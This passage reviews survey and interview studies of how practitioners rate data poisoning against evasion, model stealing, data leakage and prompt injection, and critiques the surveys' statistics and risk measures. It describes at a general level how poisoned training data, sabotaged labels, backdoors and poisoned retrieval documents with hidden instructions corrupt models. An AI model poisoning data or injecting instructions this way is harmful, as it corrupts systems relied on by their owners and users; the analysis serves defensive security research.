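People commonly choose an issue more often when they see it on a list. After the 2008 US presidential election, Pew Research Center asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. When the economy was one of five listed options, 58% chose it, but only 35% named it when they had to answer in their own words. The gap for poisoning is far larger, although the comparison is loose because practitioners could rate any number of attacks as relevant. Voters already had the economy in mind, whereas many practitioners seem to have formed a view of poisoning when the questionnaire described it to them.

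The survey therefore supports a weaker claim than its main text makes. Poisoning ranks first among attacks on machine learning both when respondents rate descriptions and when they answer in their own words, but its lead in the ratings may largely result from missing answers, and its lead in the written answers rests on a handful of mentions. It is much clearer that all of these attacks rank below everyday security concerns. When asked about their most pressing problems, few respondents mentioned poisoning or any other attack on the list.

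A more recent study, *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026), shows how readily people name poisoning once something has drawn their attention to it. Practitioners tried several methods for finding security threats in a system built on generative AI. Asked afterwards which of the threats they had found were most valuable to know about, they consistently named data poisoning, disclosure of sensitive information and prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that a language model will read. One participant called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and poisoning "silent and sneaky". Prompt injection wasn't among the five attacks in the 139-person survey, so that survey's ranking can't show whether practitioners who work with language models would still put poisoning first.

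## What reasons do practitioners give for worrying about poisoning or dismissing it?

People who dismiss poisoning most often say outsiders can't reach their training data, while people who worry about it give a wider mix of reasons. The best evidence comes from written answers in the 139-person survey, where 69 people explained a high rating for poisoning and 51 explained a low one. Two of the researchers independently labeled the reasons in each explanation, which could receive several labels, and Grosse and colleagues counted only the labels both had assigned.

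| Why poisoning is relevant | Count | Why poisoning is irrelevant | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| It matters in the respondent's application | 10 | Outsiders can't reach the data | 14 |
| It affects safety | 9 | It doesn't matter in the respondent's application | 9 |
| It harms the model's performance | 9 | Nobody would bother to attack | 8 |
| No argument given | 9 | A person checks the data | 5 |
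| It is hard to defend against | 7 | Another defense is in place | 5 |

A respondent who used AI for security called tampered training data "one of the best ways for attackers to evade the system". Smaller groups mentioned a credible attacker (5), wrong decisions (4), financial loss (3), bias (3) or having already encountered the attack (3). Among those who dismissed the risk, one wrote "no one can access the training samples", and three thought the attack was hard to carry out.

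The count of seven for "hard to defend against" is less certain than the others. It appears only in the summary table, while the text reports seven people who showed they understood the attack. The coders may have used each label seven times, or one of the two labels may be a mistake.

The coders agreed more about the reasons for worry (Cohen's kappa of 0.79) than about the reasons for dismissal (0.65). Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Both values are respectable, but the categories for dismissal overlap. One respondent thought interference very unlikely because they trained models on clinical studies that the organization ran itself. The coders classified this as a reason about the application, although it is really about access. If the other eight replies in that category were similar, 23 labels rather than 14 would be about access.

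Nine people called poisoning relevant without giving an argument, compared with four for evasion and three for membership inference. People who worried about membership inference also agreed much more on why. Twenty-one of the 45 who explained a high rating mentioned a data breach, while the most common reason for worrying about poisoning came from only 10 of 69. Practitioners seem to have a clearer idea of how a privacy attack would harm them than of what poisoning would do.

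Grosse and colleagues use "safety" for failures that happen without an attacker and "security" for failures that an attacker causes. Their table lists nine mentions of safety for poisoning and six for evasion. They describe the six as people who found evasion relevant but didn't see it as a security issue. One of the six suggested that it might be overfitting, meaning that the model had learned its training examples too closely to cope well with new ones. The nine who mentioned safety for poisoning were therefore probably thinking of an ordinary malfunction caused by bad data, not of injuries.

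### How practitioners picture the attacks

Longer interviews reveal more of the reasoning behind such answers. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 employees for *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*. They date the interviews to 2019, but 2020 is more likely because they say the COVID-19 pandemic forced them to work remotely. Participants described a project, drew the steps from data collection to finished model on a digital whiteboard, and discussed possible threats. The interviewers showed them descriptions of evasion, poisoning and membership inference only after this discussion, and asked whether each was relevant.

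Seven of the 15 doubted that attackers had the motive or the ability. Four thought someone else, such as a client or another team, should handle the problem. Nine believed that something they already had in place would protect them. These answers concern attacks on machine learning in general, but they resemble the reasons survey respondents gave for dismissing poisoning.

Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021) surveyed 83 practitioners online for *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*. (Kakkad and colleagues later described this as interviews with 72 people.) Respondents read short explanations of four attacks, including poisoning and evasion, and said whether they knew each one and had implemented a defense against it. Twenty-four percent had never heard of any of the four.

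More than half of respondents had at least heard of this type of attack, and familiarity didn't differ significantly between the four attacks (p = 0.77). Practitioners therefore probably don't rank poisoning above evasion just because they have heard of it more often, although a survey of this size could miss a modest difference. When Boenisch and colleagues asked how important it was to secure machine-learning models, 65% answered "important" or "very important", but they didn't ask which attack was the most worrying. The importance ratings had almost no correlation with how well people knew the attacks and defenses, so practitioners can consider security important without having any particular attack in mind.

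Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers to find out why companies don't adopt defenses. They recruited people through the freelancing site Upwork and didn't mention security, so the sample should be less biased toward people interested in security. Nearly half of the participants didn't know about adversarial machine learning, and only one had implemented a defense against it.

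Several participants worried about their data but not about their models. One data scientist said that "the data should not get leaked" and could think of no risk specific to models. Even participants who liked the idea of defenses had short deadlines and unclear responsibilities, and some wouldn't accept any loss of accuracy. A company may therefore lack defenses without having concluded that poisoning is irrelevant.

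None of the three teams reports how many participants brought up poisoning themselves.

| Study | How the researchers describe poisoning | Unprompted mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Bieringer and colleagues | An attack on training that lowers accuracy or installs a backdoor | 10 of 15 mentioned some attack on machine learning before the interviewers asked, with no count for poisoning |
| Boenisch and colleagues | An attacker adds records to the training data, so the model learns things it shouldn't | None possible, because the questionnaire named the attack |
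| Mink and colleagues | Manipulating training data to lower accuracy or install a backdoor | No count |

In a pilot study, Boenisch and colleagues asked 41 people at AI-related companies and 32 students an open question about the threats they knew. The researchers identified four attacks in the answers, including poisoning, so at least one person must have described it, but the researchers don't say how many did. The seven mentions in the 139-person survey are still the only count of unprompted concern about poisoning in these four studies.

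### Accidents and break-ins

A respondent to the 139-person survey described "something kind of like a poisoning attack" on a malware detector. One family of malware had become so common in the training data that the new model performed worse than the old one. The cause was a badly configured filter. An attacker could have had much the same effect by flooding the data with those files, and the team could rule out an attack only by tracing the problem to its source.

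Another respondent reported the reverse. Employees of a partner company were labeling training data, felt threatened by automation, and either stalled or sabotaged the work. Stalling isn't poisoning because it only delays the data, but deliberately entering wrong labels is, even though it requires no technical skill. Someone who saw only the finished labels would probably have blamed the errors on carelessness.

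Some practitioners also confuse poisoning with ordinary break-ins. Bieringer and colleagues asked about backdoors, meaning behavior that a model learns from its training data, but one participant thought of malicious code in Python modules, the software packages that programmers install. That is a real danger, but a different one. Another participant said that a poisoner would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure. The attack the interviewers had in mind arrives in data that users upload, so the cloud provider's security wouldn't stop it.

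Some people mistake poisoning for a break-in, but there is little sign that practitioners generally treat the two as the same thing. When Bieringer and colleagues checked which topics came up together in the interviews, they found that model stealing often came up alongside ordinary theft of code, but poisoning had no particular link to any conventional security problem.

A short definition may not be enough to prevent such mistakes. Mink and colleagues gave participants a definition of adversarial machine learning with several examples, but some still misunderstood what an attacker would need or which defenses would work until they discussed it in detail. Respondents to the 139-person survey were given two sentences about each attack and had no interviewer to correct misunderstandings.

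### Does the confusion inflate concern or hide it?

Anyone who has trained a model is familiar with bad data, so a description of poisoning may remind people of problems they have already had. The nine "safety" replies give a rough idea of how much this could affect the ratings. If all nine people were worried about accidents and we leave them out, the share of high ratings among people who explained their rating of poisoning falls from 58% to 54%.

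Evasion has the same problem, though. Leaving out its six "safety" replies lowers its share from 52% to 49%, so poisoning's lead over evasion stays at about five points. Poisoning's lead over model stealing almost disappears, because model stealing had 53% and there are few obvious accidents to confuse it with.

More of the worry about poisoning could be worry about bad data in general. Nineteen labels were for harm to performance, wrong decisions, financial loss or bias, all of which can follow from an ordinary data error. The nine about performance also add little to the description people had just read, in which the attacker alters training data "to harm model performance". But the consequences of an attack are a good reason to worry about it, and people who mention them haven't necessarily confused attacks with errors. Evasion received 18 labels for performance, decisions and bias from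 fewer people, so worry about bad data doesn't explain poisoning's lead over evasion either.

Teams can also miss poisoning by mistaking it for an error, in which case they will fix the data without looking for an attacker. None of the participants interviewed by Mink and colleagues monitored their models for attacks. One compared current data with the previous month's to see whether they had changed, and another investigated errors when a client complained. Either method might reveal a problem, but the obvious explanation would be a change in the market or a bug.

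The survey by Boenisch and colleagues suggests the same. Cleaning training data and tracking its origin were among the methods that up to half of respondents had implemented. Only 10–20% said they had implemented a defense against any given attack. (The paper describes this as implementing an attack, but the question was about preventing one.) Some practitioners may therefore already be removing poisoned records without thinking of it as security.

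The two effects influence different answers, so they don't simply cancel out. Familiarity with bad data probably modestly raises the ratings people give after reading a description of poisoning. Mistaking sabotage for error makes people less likely to recognize an attack or to name poisoning as a problem they have. Nobody knows how large the second effect is, because none of these researchers checked participants' data for unnoticed poisoning.

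### Which reasons for dismissing poisoning hold up?

Lack of outside access is the best reason to dismiss poisoning, if it is true. But some respondents may have meant only that outsiders can't log in to the database, which is a much weaker claim. Like the owner of the spam filter, a company can store its training data securely and still have collected it from people it has no reason to trust.

Many practitioners don't know enough about their data to claim that it is safe. Several of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed considered their data safe because it was internal, without knowing whether anyone had protected it. One participant received data from a client and went straight to training. Another collected data from e-commerce websites, where sellers can presumably change what they post. The sabotaged labels came from a partner's employees, who needed access for their work.

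The argument that poisoning isn't relevant to the application is sound in the clinical example, at least for attacks by outsiders. An organization that runs its own studies knows who collects the data, and an attacker would probably have to be one of those people or work through them. The argument is weaker when respondents say "not relevant in our application" only because they can't think of an attack.

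It is often reasonable to doubt that anyone would want to poison a model, since poisoning takes effort and most models aren't worth attacking. One participant who worked in medicine, interviewed by Bieringer and colleagues, couldn't see what anyone would gain from fooling the company's model, and that may well be right. But such doubts usually assume an outsider who wants to change a particular prediction. The labelers who felt threatened by automation had a different motive, which a model's developers might never have considered. Doubt about motive is least convincing for spam filters and fraud detectors, because the people they are meant to stop already have a reason to defeat them.

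Human checks stop some attacks but not others. A reviewer could notice scam emails marked as "not spam", and so prevent the backdoor in the spam filter example, but would approve the junk emails stuffed with dictionary words because they really are spam. Checking by hand also becomes impractical as a dataset grows.

One respondent defended against poisoning by using very little public data. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the attack on the spam filter needed relatively few messages. The three people who thought poisoning was hard to carry out have some support from Schwarzschild and colleagues, who found that two published attacks worked much less well against models trained by standard methods. That argument applies to sophisticated attacks, but not to a labeler who enters wrong answers.

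The weakest reason for dismissing poisoning is not having seen much of it. One participant interviewed by Bieringer and colleagues worked at a company that let users upload images, and knew that some might try to get around its rules. The participant said poisoning was "not really a concern" because the company hadn't observed much of this yet. That is reassuring only if the company was looking for poisoned data, and the participant didn't mention any such checks.

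## Does the ranking change with who is asked and which systems they run?

In the 139-person survey, poisoning ranked first or tied for first in nearly every group that Grosse and colleagues compared. The groups differed much more in how highly they rated the attacks overall than in how they ordered them. It is less clear whether poisoning ranks as high among teams that use language models built by other companies, mainly because most recent studies of such teams did not include a ranking of it.

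### People who have studied the attacks

Forty of the 139 respondents had taken a lecture or an intensive course in adversarial machine learning. They gave poisoning a mean rating of 2.88, compared with 2.17 from the other 99 (p = 0.01). But they also rated the other four attacks higher, by slightly more. Poisoning's lead over evasion was therefore smaller among people with this training (0.23) than among those without it (0.44).

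| Attack | Mean with training | Mean without training | Published gap | Estimated gap among people who gave a rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 2.88 | 2.17 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Evasion | 2.65 | 1.73 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Backdoor | 2.38 | 1.51 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Membership inference | 2.40 | 1.42 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Model stealing | 2.35 | 1.44 | 0.9 | −0.1 |

The last column corrects for missing answers in the same way as the earlier whole-sample estimate, with each missing rating counted as −1. By this estimate, almost everyone with training rated poisoning, while about one in ten people without training gave no rating. For model stealing, about 6% of trained people and 33% of untrained people gave no rating. Much of the published gap therefore seems to come from untrained people skipping questions rather than being less worried. If missing ratings counted as −2, the gaps would be between 0.3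 and 0.6, still well below the published figures.

The same problem is clearer when people are grouped by general training in machine learning. The 25 people without it gave poisoning a mean rating of 1.56, compared with 2.55 for everyone else (p = 0.07). But about nine of the 25 probably gave no rating, and the other 16 would then have averaged about 2.9, higher than the 2.6 for people with the training. A low group average can therefore hide quite high ratings, though there are too few people here to show that knowing less makes anyone more worried.

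### Does a course reveal the danger or just make it familiar?

Some of the gap for poisoning remains after this correction, and it has several possible explanations. A course may teach people about a real danger, such as that an attacker can corrupt a spam filter by sending junk mail, without breaking into the company's database. A course may also just make the attack familiar, since a person who has spent weeks studying poisoning is unlikely to call it irrelevant. Or people who were already worried may be more likely to take the course. Grosse and colleagues call this a "chicken-egg problem", and their survey can't resolve it because they questioned each person only once.

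Training doesn't seem to have made people say yes to everything. The 40 trained respondents rated the made-up control threat only slightly higher than the others did (0.52 against 0.15, p = 0.33), but the comparison is weak because many people probably skipped this item.

Trained people also didn't estimate a significantly higher risk of an attack on their own systems in the next 12 months. If courses had taught them that their systems were in danger, this estimate should have been higher too, so the result fits better with the idea that courses change which attacks people recognize as relevant. But it deserves some caution, because the appendix gives the two groups' average estimates as 5.5 and 4.93 on a scale that stopped at 5.

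Kakkad and colleagues report an "expertise effect" among their 12 professionals, in which those with a background in cybersecurity were more concerned about attacks on machine learning. Their tables don't support this. The answers they analyze are about how relevant security is to machine learning, which isn't quite the same as concern. Only one of the seven people with a cybersecurity education answered "extremely relevant", compared with three of the five without one.

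Kakkad and colleagues also calculated their p-values incorrectly. Fisher's exact test adds up the probabilities of the observed table and of every other table that is at least as unlikely, but they used only the probability of the observed table. The full test raises the p-value from 0.017 to 0.80 for experience in cybersecurity, from 0.035 to 0.07 for education in cybersecurity, and from 0.001 to 0.73 for education in privacy.

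Their second study looked more directly at what teaching does. Fifteen students tried two 15-minute hacking puzzles. The first was to train a text classifier by typing in sentences, and twelve students solved it. The second was to poison a bakery's chatbot so that it would misclassify orders for a particular cookie, and nobody solved it. Afterwards, more students than before disagreed that machine learning and security are unrelated. Half an hour of practice may therefore shift opinions even when the attack fails, but the researchers had no comparison group and didn't ask how worried the students were about poisoning.

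Recruiting specialists from security communities makes every attack look more worrying but does little to put poisoning first. If everyone in the 139-person survey had been trained, and had answered like the 40 who were, poisoning's mean would have been 2.88 instead of 2.37, but its lead over evasion would have fallen from 0.38 to 0.23. Recruitment therefore affects a statement like "most practitioners consider poisoning relevant" more than it affects the ranking.

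Expertise probably matters more when people have to bring up the attack themselves. In *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK about the challenges of making AI trustworthy. Three of the six who worked in IT infrastructure or cybersecurity raised "data poisoning and adversarial attacks". None of the other nine, who worked in areas such as data analytics, marketing and customer support, did so. This split would be fairly unlikely by chance (p = 0.04), although the study wasn't set up to test it.

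### Security companies, hospitals and job titles

The 15 respondents from IT security companies rated backdoors at 3.0, far above the 1.6 from everyone else (p = 0.002). They also rated poisoning at 3.0, compared with 2.3 from the others, but this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Security staff may still worry more about poisoning too, since the 0.7 gap is as large as the one between trained and untrained people, and with only 15 people in the group, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

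Missing answers exaggerate the gap for backdoors too. All 15 security respondents must have rated them, because even one missing answer, recorded as a negative number, would not fit the group's published mean and standard deviation. About a quarter of the other respondents probably gave no rating, and the rest probably averaged about 2.5. If so, the real gap is closer to 0.5 than to 1.4.

Security staff in the survey ranked poisoning and backdoors equally. The Microsoft interviews included many cybersecurity organizations, and if these organizations shared the security staff's views, they would have split their votes between the two options instead of favoring poisoning alone. Poisoning also came first among the 124 survey respondents outside IT security (2.30, with evasion next at 1.90), though missing answers may account for most of this lead too.

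The 18 people working in healthcare were about as worried about membership inference as the rest of the sample, with a mean rating of 1.67 compared with 1.71. Grosse and colleagues had expected them to be more worried, because the attack threatens patient records. The paper doesn't give the healthcare workers' rating of poisoning.

Technical and non-technical staff didn't differ significantly on any of the five attacks. For poisoning, the two groups averaged 2.46 and 2.21 (p = 0.39), but it isn't certain which average belongs to which group. The paper reports 48 technical and 91 non-technical respondents, yet machine-learning engineers, machine-learning researchers and data scientists alone come to about 90 people. The researchers probably swapped the labels, which wouldn't change the finding that the groups didn't differ significantly.

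### Teams that use language models

Most respondents to the 139-person survey worked with supervised learning, in which a team trains a model on labeled examples, as in the spam filter. Many companies now use a language model that somebody else trained. Two studies from 2026 covered security staff at such companies.

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 security operations center workers from 17 organizations. These centers watch an organization's systems for attacks. Karaosman, Rizvani and Pekaric (2026), in *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance*, studied how banks use AI, including language models, to gather and analyze information about attackers. Neither study ranked attacks, and the other two recent studies offer only a little more.

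| Study | Sample | What the researchers asked | Position of poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCormack and colleagues | 15 interviews | What challenges people face in making AI trustworthy | 3 of 15 raised it or another adversarial attack |
| Kakkad and colleagues | 12 professionals, of whom 8 answered | Which statement "could be true about any Neural Network" | First, with 5 of 8 answers |
| Karaosman and colleagues | 6 interviews and 14 survey responses | Whether people had met adversarial threats, with poisoning as an example | No ranking |
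| Thurner and colleagues | 25 interviews | How serious five risks of language models are | Not on the list, but participants raised it |

Data poisoning ranks first in only one survey in the table, and that survey provides little evidence about language models. Kakkad and colleagues recruited some of their participants at a conference in March 2023 and asked about neural networks in general. The options covered altered inputs, poisoned training data, reverse engineering and privacy violations, but not prompt injection.

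Thurner and colleagues had participants rate hallucinations (made-up answers), bias, declining performance over time, leaks of private data and excessive reliance on the model. Participants rated excessive reliance highest in almost all of the interviews. The researchers left out poisoning and prompt injection because they wanted a list of consequences rather than methods of attack. Many participants brought up such attacks anyway and expressed strong concern.

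This is better evidence of spontaneous concern than the seven mentions of poisoning in the 139-person survey, but it comes from security professionals, and Thurner and colleagues don't count poisoning separately. Most of the examples they quote are about other problems. One participant warned that prompt injection could "completely take over" a model, and another had found that a badly configured assistant gave access to every employee's salary. Participants may have been less worried about poisoning than its place in the researchers' summary suggests.

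In the finance study, the leader of a cyber defense team said the team wouldn't rely on AI for high-stakes monitoring without safeguards against poisoning and manipulation of the model. He sounded seriously concerned, but the interview guide had given poisoning as an example of a threat, so he may not have thought of it himself. The survey asked specifically about attackers manipulating customer-facing chatbots into revealing sensitive information. Seven of the 14 respondents were very concerned, three were somewhat concerned and four had already encountered such misuse. Karaosman and colleagues didn't ask a similar question about poisoning.

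### Poisoning beside data leakage and prompt injection

Larger surveys give a clearer picture of data leakage than of prompt injection. For its *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* report, Darktrace, which sells security software, asked security professionals about their "top concerns with AI usage" in their computing environment. "Exposure of sensitive data" came first with 61%, followed by privacy violations (56%), misuse of AI tools (51%), flaws in those tools' software (49%) and unauthorized use (39%). "Model integrity risks (e.g., poisoning, adversarial)" came sixth of eight with 34%.

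The eight percentages add up to 332%, so respondents could evidently choose several concerns. The sixth option combined poisoning with other attacks on models, so at most 34% chose it because of poisoning, and the true share may be much lower. Prompt injection had no option of its own, so someone worried about it might have chosen misuse of AI tools, exposure of sensitive data or model integrity risks.

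An article on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, repeats Darktrace's three leading percentages and describes them all as worries about manipulated systems. That reads too much into the answers, because sensitive data can also leak without an attacker, when an employee pastes it into a chatbot. A security chief interviewed by Thurner and colleagues described employees sending company data to their private email so they could put it into ChatGPT.

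The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* draws on 804 respondents from 92 countries, according to AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences*. In the previous year's edition, 47% named the "advancement of adversarial capabilities" as their top concern about generative AI and 22% named data leaks. In the 2026 edition, data leaks moved ahead. "Adversarial capabilities" here means what attackers can do with AI, such as writing more convincing scam emails, and doesn't include attacks on AI models. The reversal therefore doesn't show whether concern about poisoning has risen or fallen.

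Many companies that buy AI may have no considered opinion on poisoning. The UK government's *AI Cyber Security Survey Report* asked businesses whether they expected AI companies to build particular security features into their models and systems. Thirty-nine percent said no and 33% were unsure. The question didn't mention poisoning, but businesses with no expectations about a supplier's security have probably not thought much about the supplier's training data.

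On the evidence so far, data leakage worries more people than poisoning does. It ranks well ahead in Darktrace's survey, but in McCormack and colleagues' study, three people mentioned sensitive data leaking into a model, the same number as for poisoning and other adversarial attacks. Data problems were also the most common answers to the open question in the older 139-person survey. Prompt injection is harder to place because the 2026 threat-modeling study described earlier didn't rank it against poisoning or data leakage.

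### Which teams have anything to poison?

A company that only sends questions to a vendor's model trains nothing, so an attacker would have to poison the vendor's data. The company can't easily check for this because the data behind such models aren't public, as participants pointed out at a US government meeting on software supply chains (*S3C2 Summit 2025-07*, 2026). They also said an attacker might poison the data by posting fake software packages on a site such as Stack Overflow, from which models learn to program.

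Low concern in such a company may mean that people consider poisoning the vendor's problem. One security engineer told Thurner and colleagues the same about bias in training data: "it's really not up to us". A developer of malware detectors who retrains a model every week is in a very different position, so comparing their ratings doesn't show that poisoning has become less worrying.

The comparison is fairer if the company adapts the model, for example by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on the company's own examples. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that attackers can poison a model at this stage, or through the feedback on whether it has done its job correctly. A company that fine-tunes a support assistant on customers' messages faces much the same problem as the owner of the spam filter.

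Many companies instead use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a store of documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model along with the question. If an attacker changes the warranty terms in a product manual, the assistant will repeat the false terms, although nobody has retrained the model. This isn't strictly data poisoning, because the manual isn't training data. But *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses the term "poisoned retrieval corpora" and lists prompt injection among the resulting risks, since a document can also contain hidden instructions. Two survey respondents worried about the same altered manual could therefore reasonably select different risks.

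Most of the teams that Thurner and colleagues interviewed seem to have had little retrieval or fine-tuning data of their own to poison. Retrieval came up in almost all of the interviews, but only one participant reported using it. Participants liked the idea of fine-tuning but said they lacked the data, resources or expertise. Their models did read material from outside, such as suspicious emails, where an attacker would hide a prompt injection. Such a team could reasonably worry about prompt injection first, while a team that trains its own models could reasonably put poisoning first. None of the four recent studies reports ratings of poisoning separately for the two kinds of team.

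## Do the surveys measure risk?

Security managers usually define the risk of an event as its likelihood multiplied by the loss it would cause. None of the surveys described so far ranks attacks that way. Respondents said which attack would affect them most or how relevant an attack was to their work, but nobody estimated both how likely poisoning was and how much loss it would cause.

Risk has a fairly standard definition that combines likelihood and impact. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) describes Factor Analysis of Information Risk, a method that models risk from how often a loss happens and how large it probably is. Grosse and colleagues point out that ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, also calls for assessing both likelihood and impact.

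Siva Kumar and colleagues use the same two factors later in their paper on the Microsoft interviews. They suggest that developers assess impact by working through how someone could attack a system, and that an independent security team assess likelihood by attacking it.

### An example in which the rankings differ

Suppose a company makes the following estimates. The numbers are invented.

| Event | Loss if it happens | Chance in a given year | Expected loss per year |
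|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | $5,000,000 | 0.2% | $10,000 |
| Data leak | $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |

If an interviewer asked which event would affect the company most, the security manager would correctly answer poisoning, which costs ten times as much as a leak. But a leak is fifty times as likely, so its risk (likelihood times cost) is five times as high. Over ten years, the company has about a 65% chance of at least one leak and a 2% chance of at least one poisoning.

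The difference matters when the company decides what to spend. Halving the chance of a leak saves an expected $25,000 a year, while preventing poisoning altogether saves only $10,000.

The ranking by risk depends on a probability that is very hard to estimate. Poisoning would rank above the leak if its yearly chance were above 1%, and few companies have the data to tell 0.2% from 1%. A company can also sensibly worry about more than expected loss. If it has $2 million in reserves, it could survive a leak but not a poisoning, so its manager might reasonably worry more about poisoning even with accurate estimates of both risks.

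Huwyler calls poisoning a "high-impact, low-frequency" risk, which is the pattern in this example, but doesn't estimate either quantity. Huwyler also sorts 133 incidents from May to November 2025, taken from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. Of these, 81 were misuse of AI, 36 were unreliable outputs and seven were supply chain problems, which leaves nine for the other six categories, including poisoning. That is consistent with a low frequency, although a public database would miss any poisoning that the victim never noticed or disclosed.

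### How the questions were worded

The Microsoft interviewers asked which attack "would" affect an organization the most. To answer, people had to imagine that the attack had happened, so its likelihood didn't matter much.

In the 139-person survey, Grosse and colleagues told people to think about how each threat might take effect in their own systems, then asked whether they considered it "relevant in your work". A respondent could take "relevant" to mean likely, harmful or just possible. The researchers asked about likelihood separately, as "the risk of becoming a victim" of any attack on the organization's AI within 12 months. "Risk" in that question most naturally means likelihood alone.

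Only 17% of respondents, or about 24 people, rated the likelihood of any attack on their AI in the coming year as high or very high, while half rated it as low or very low. Yet at least 69 people gave poisoning a high relevance rating, so at least 45 of them did so without rating the likelihood of an attack of any kind as high or very high.

The respondents' written reasons help to explain this. Of the labels applied to reasons for giving poisoning a high rating, 28 were for consequences, such as poor performance or financial loss. About 15 were for things that make an attack more likely to happen or succeed, such as a credible attacker or the difficulty of defending against the attack.

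People who gave poisoning a low rating mostly argued that an attack was unlikely to happen or succeed. Thirty-five labels were for reasons of this kind, such as outsiders' lack of access to the data. None of the reasons that Grosse and colleagues report was that the damage would be small. Respondents did make that kind of argument about other attacks, and nine dismissed membership inference because their data weren't sensitive.

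Some people who rated poisoning high and some who rated it low may have agreed about the facts. Someone who thinks that poisoning would do serious damage but that hardly anyone could carry it out could choose either "very relevant" or "irrelevant", depending on whether they think first of the damage or the likelihood.

### Rating harm and likelihood separately

Mirsky, Demontis and colleagues came closer to measuring risk in *The Threat of Offensive AI to Organizations* (2021). They surveyed 22 experts in AI and security, half from academia and half from companies and government agencies. The team included Siva Kumar, first author of the Microsoft interviews, and Biggio, who later worked on the 139-person survey.

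The questionnaire had 204 questions, most of them about techniques that use AI to attack an organization or that attack its AI. The experts rated four aspects of each technique from 1 to 7:

- Profit (P) is how much an attacker gains by using AI instead of other methods.
- Achievability (A) is how easily the attacker can build and use the necessary AI.
- Defeatability (D) is how easily the defender can detect or prevent the attack.
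- Harm (H) is how much damage the attack can do, including the cost of dealing with it.

Mirsky and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated a threat score:

T = H × ½(P + A) / D

The average of profit and achievability represents the attacker's motivation. The researchers divide this average by defeatability and call the result risk, which they say can be viewed as the likelihood that the attack happens or succeeds. They then multiply this result by harm to get the threat score, which is therefore closest to risk in the usual sense.

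Splitting the question like this can change the ranking. Suppose one attack scores 0.9 for harm, 0.4 for both profit and achievability, and 0.5 for defeatability. Its threat score is 0.9 × 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.72. Another attack scores only 0.6 for harm but 0.8 for both profit and achievability, with the same defeatability. Its threat score is 0.6 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.96, so it ranks above the more harmful attack.

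Impersonation is first in the published ranking, followed by spear phishing and theft of AI models. Automated phishing campaigns are sixth of 32 techniques, although the experts thought they were relatively easy to defeat. Mirsky and colleagues suggest that AI lets attackers send so many convincing messages that some will succeed even if 99% fail.

Poisoning isn't in the ranking because it wasn't one of the techniques the experts rated. The paper discusses it as a way to sabotage an organization's models and, under "evading email filter", mentions sending junk mail for a filter to learn from. Evading email filters came 14th, but that rating is mainly about getting past a filter. "Persistent backdoors", which came 18th, are hidden ways back into a hacked computer and have nothing to do with training data.

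The experts did rank a few other attacks on AI. Model theft came well ahead of evading email filters and of evading intrusion and malware detectors (22nd). That agrees with the Microsoft interviews, where more organizations chose model theft than adversarial examples. But biometric spoofing, which includes fooling face recognition with altered inputs, came fourth, so the experts didn't rate every kind of evasion low. It isn't known whether poisoning would still come first if people rated its harm and likelihood separately.

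The ranking also depended on who answered. Academics ranked biometric spoofing first, but experts from industry and government ranked reverse engineering of software first and didn't have biometric spoofing in their top ten. This is a reason for some caution about the 139-person survey, because a quarter of its respondents were academics.

Even for the techniques it covers, the threat score is a rough measure. Nobody estimated a probability or a sum of money, and because the score is divided by defeatability, it changes sharply when a low defeatability rating changes slightly. If the average defeatability rating falls from 3 to 2 out of 7, the score doubles, assuming the 1-to-7 scale is converted to a 0-to-1 scale. Huwyler warns that risk matrices, which combine ratings such as "high" and "low", have produced arbitrary and inconsistent results, and a score built from ratings could easily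 have the same problem. The 22 experts were also hardly a random sample, since several of their institutions, including Microsoft and the University of Cagliari, also employed members of the research team.

Later events give the ranking some support. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) reports that the predictions about social engineering, exploit development and information gathering, the three highest-scoring categories, have come true. But it also finds plenty of research on techniques the experts ranked low, such as using AI to choose which machine to attack next inside a network (26th). The predictions may have come true mostly because AI improved at nearly everything.

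Another approach is to assess one system at a time. *FRAME* (2025) presents a method that scores each attack by its feasibility under the system's conditions, its success rate and its impact. A company could use this to compare poisoning with evasion for its own spam filter. But feasibility and success rate don't measure how likely anyone is to try the attack. A spam filter and a model that forecasts crop yields might be equally easy to poison, yet far more people have a reason to attack the spam filter.

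### Does concern go with anything else?

Relevance ratings might rise and fall with risk even if they don't measure it. Grosse and colleagues tested this with ordinal regression, a method for predicting answers on an ordered scale. People who thought an attack on their AI was more likely in the next 12 months also rated poisoning (p = 0.002) and evasion (p = 0.003) as more relevant.

The researchers report no such link for the other attacks. This counts against the idea that some people give high answers to everything, because they should then have rated all the attacks higher. But missing answers could explain part of the link. They were probably counted as −1, which would make anyone who skipped both questions appear to have a low estimate and little concern. People also estimated the likelihood shortly before rating the attacks, and may have wanted their answers to be consistent. The paper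 doesn't give the size of the effect.

Respondents' past experience of attacks didn't predict how concerned they were about any of the attacks in the survey. This is a little surprising, because people tend to judge an event as more likely when they can easily remember an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. But the question about past experience covered any "circumvention" of an AI system, and some respondents described incidents such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Remembering such an incident would give someone little reason to worry about poisoning. The result also can't show whether a famous case such as Tay affects concern, since people can remember Tay without having experienced an attack.

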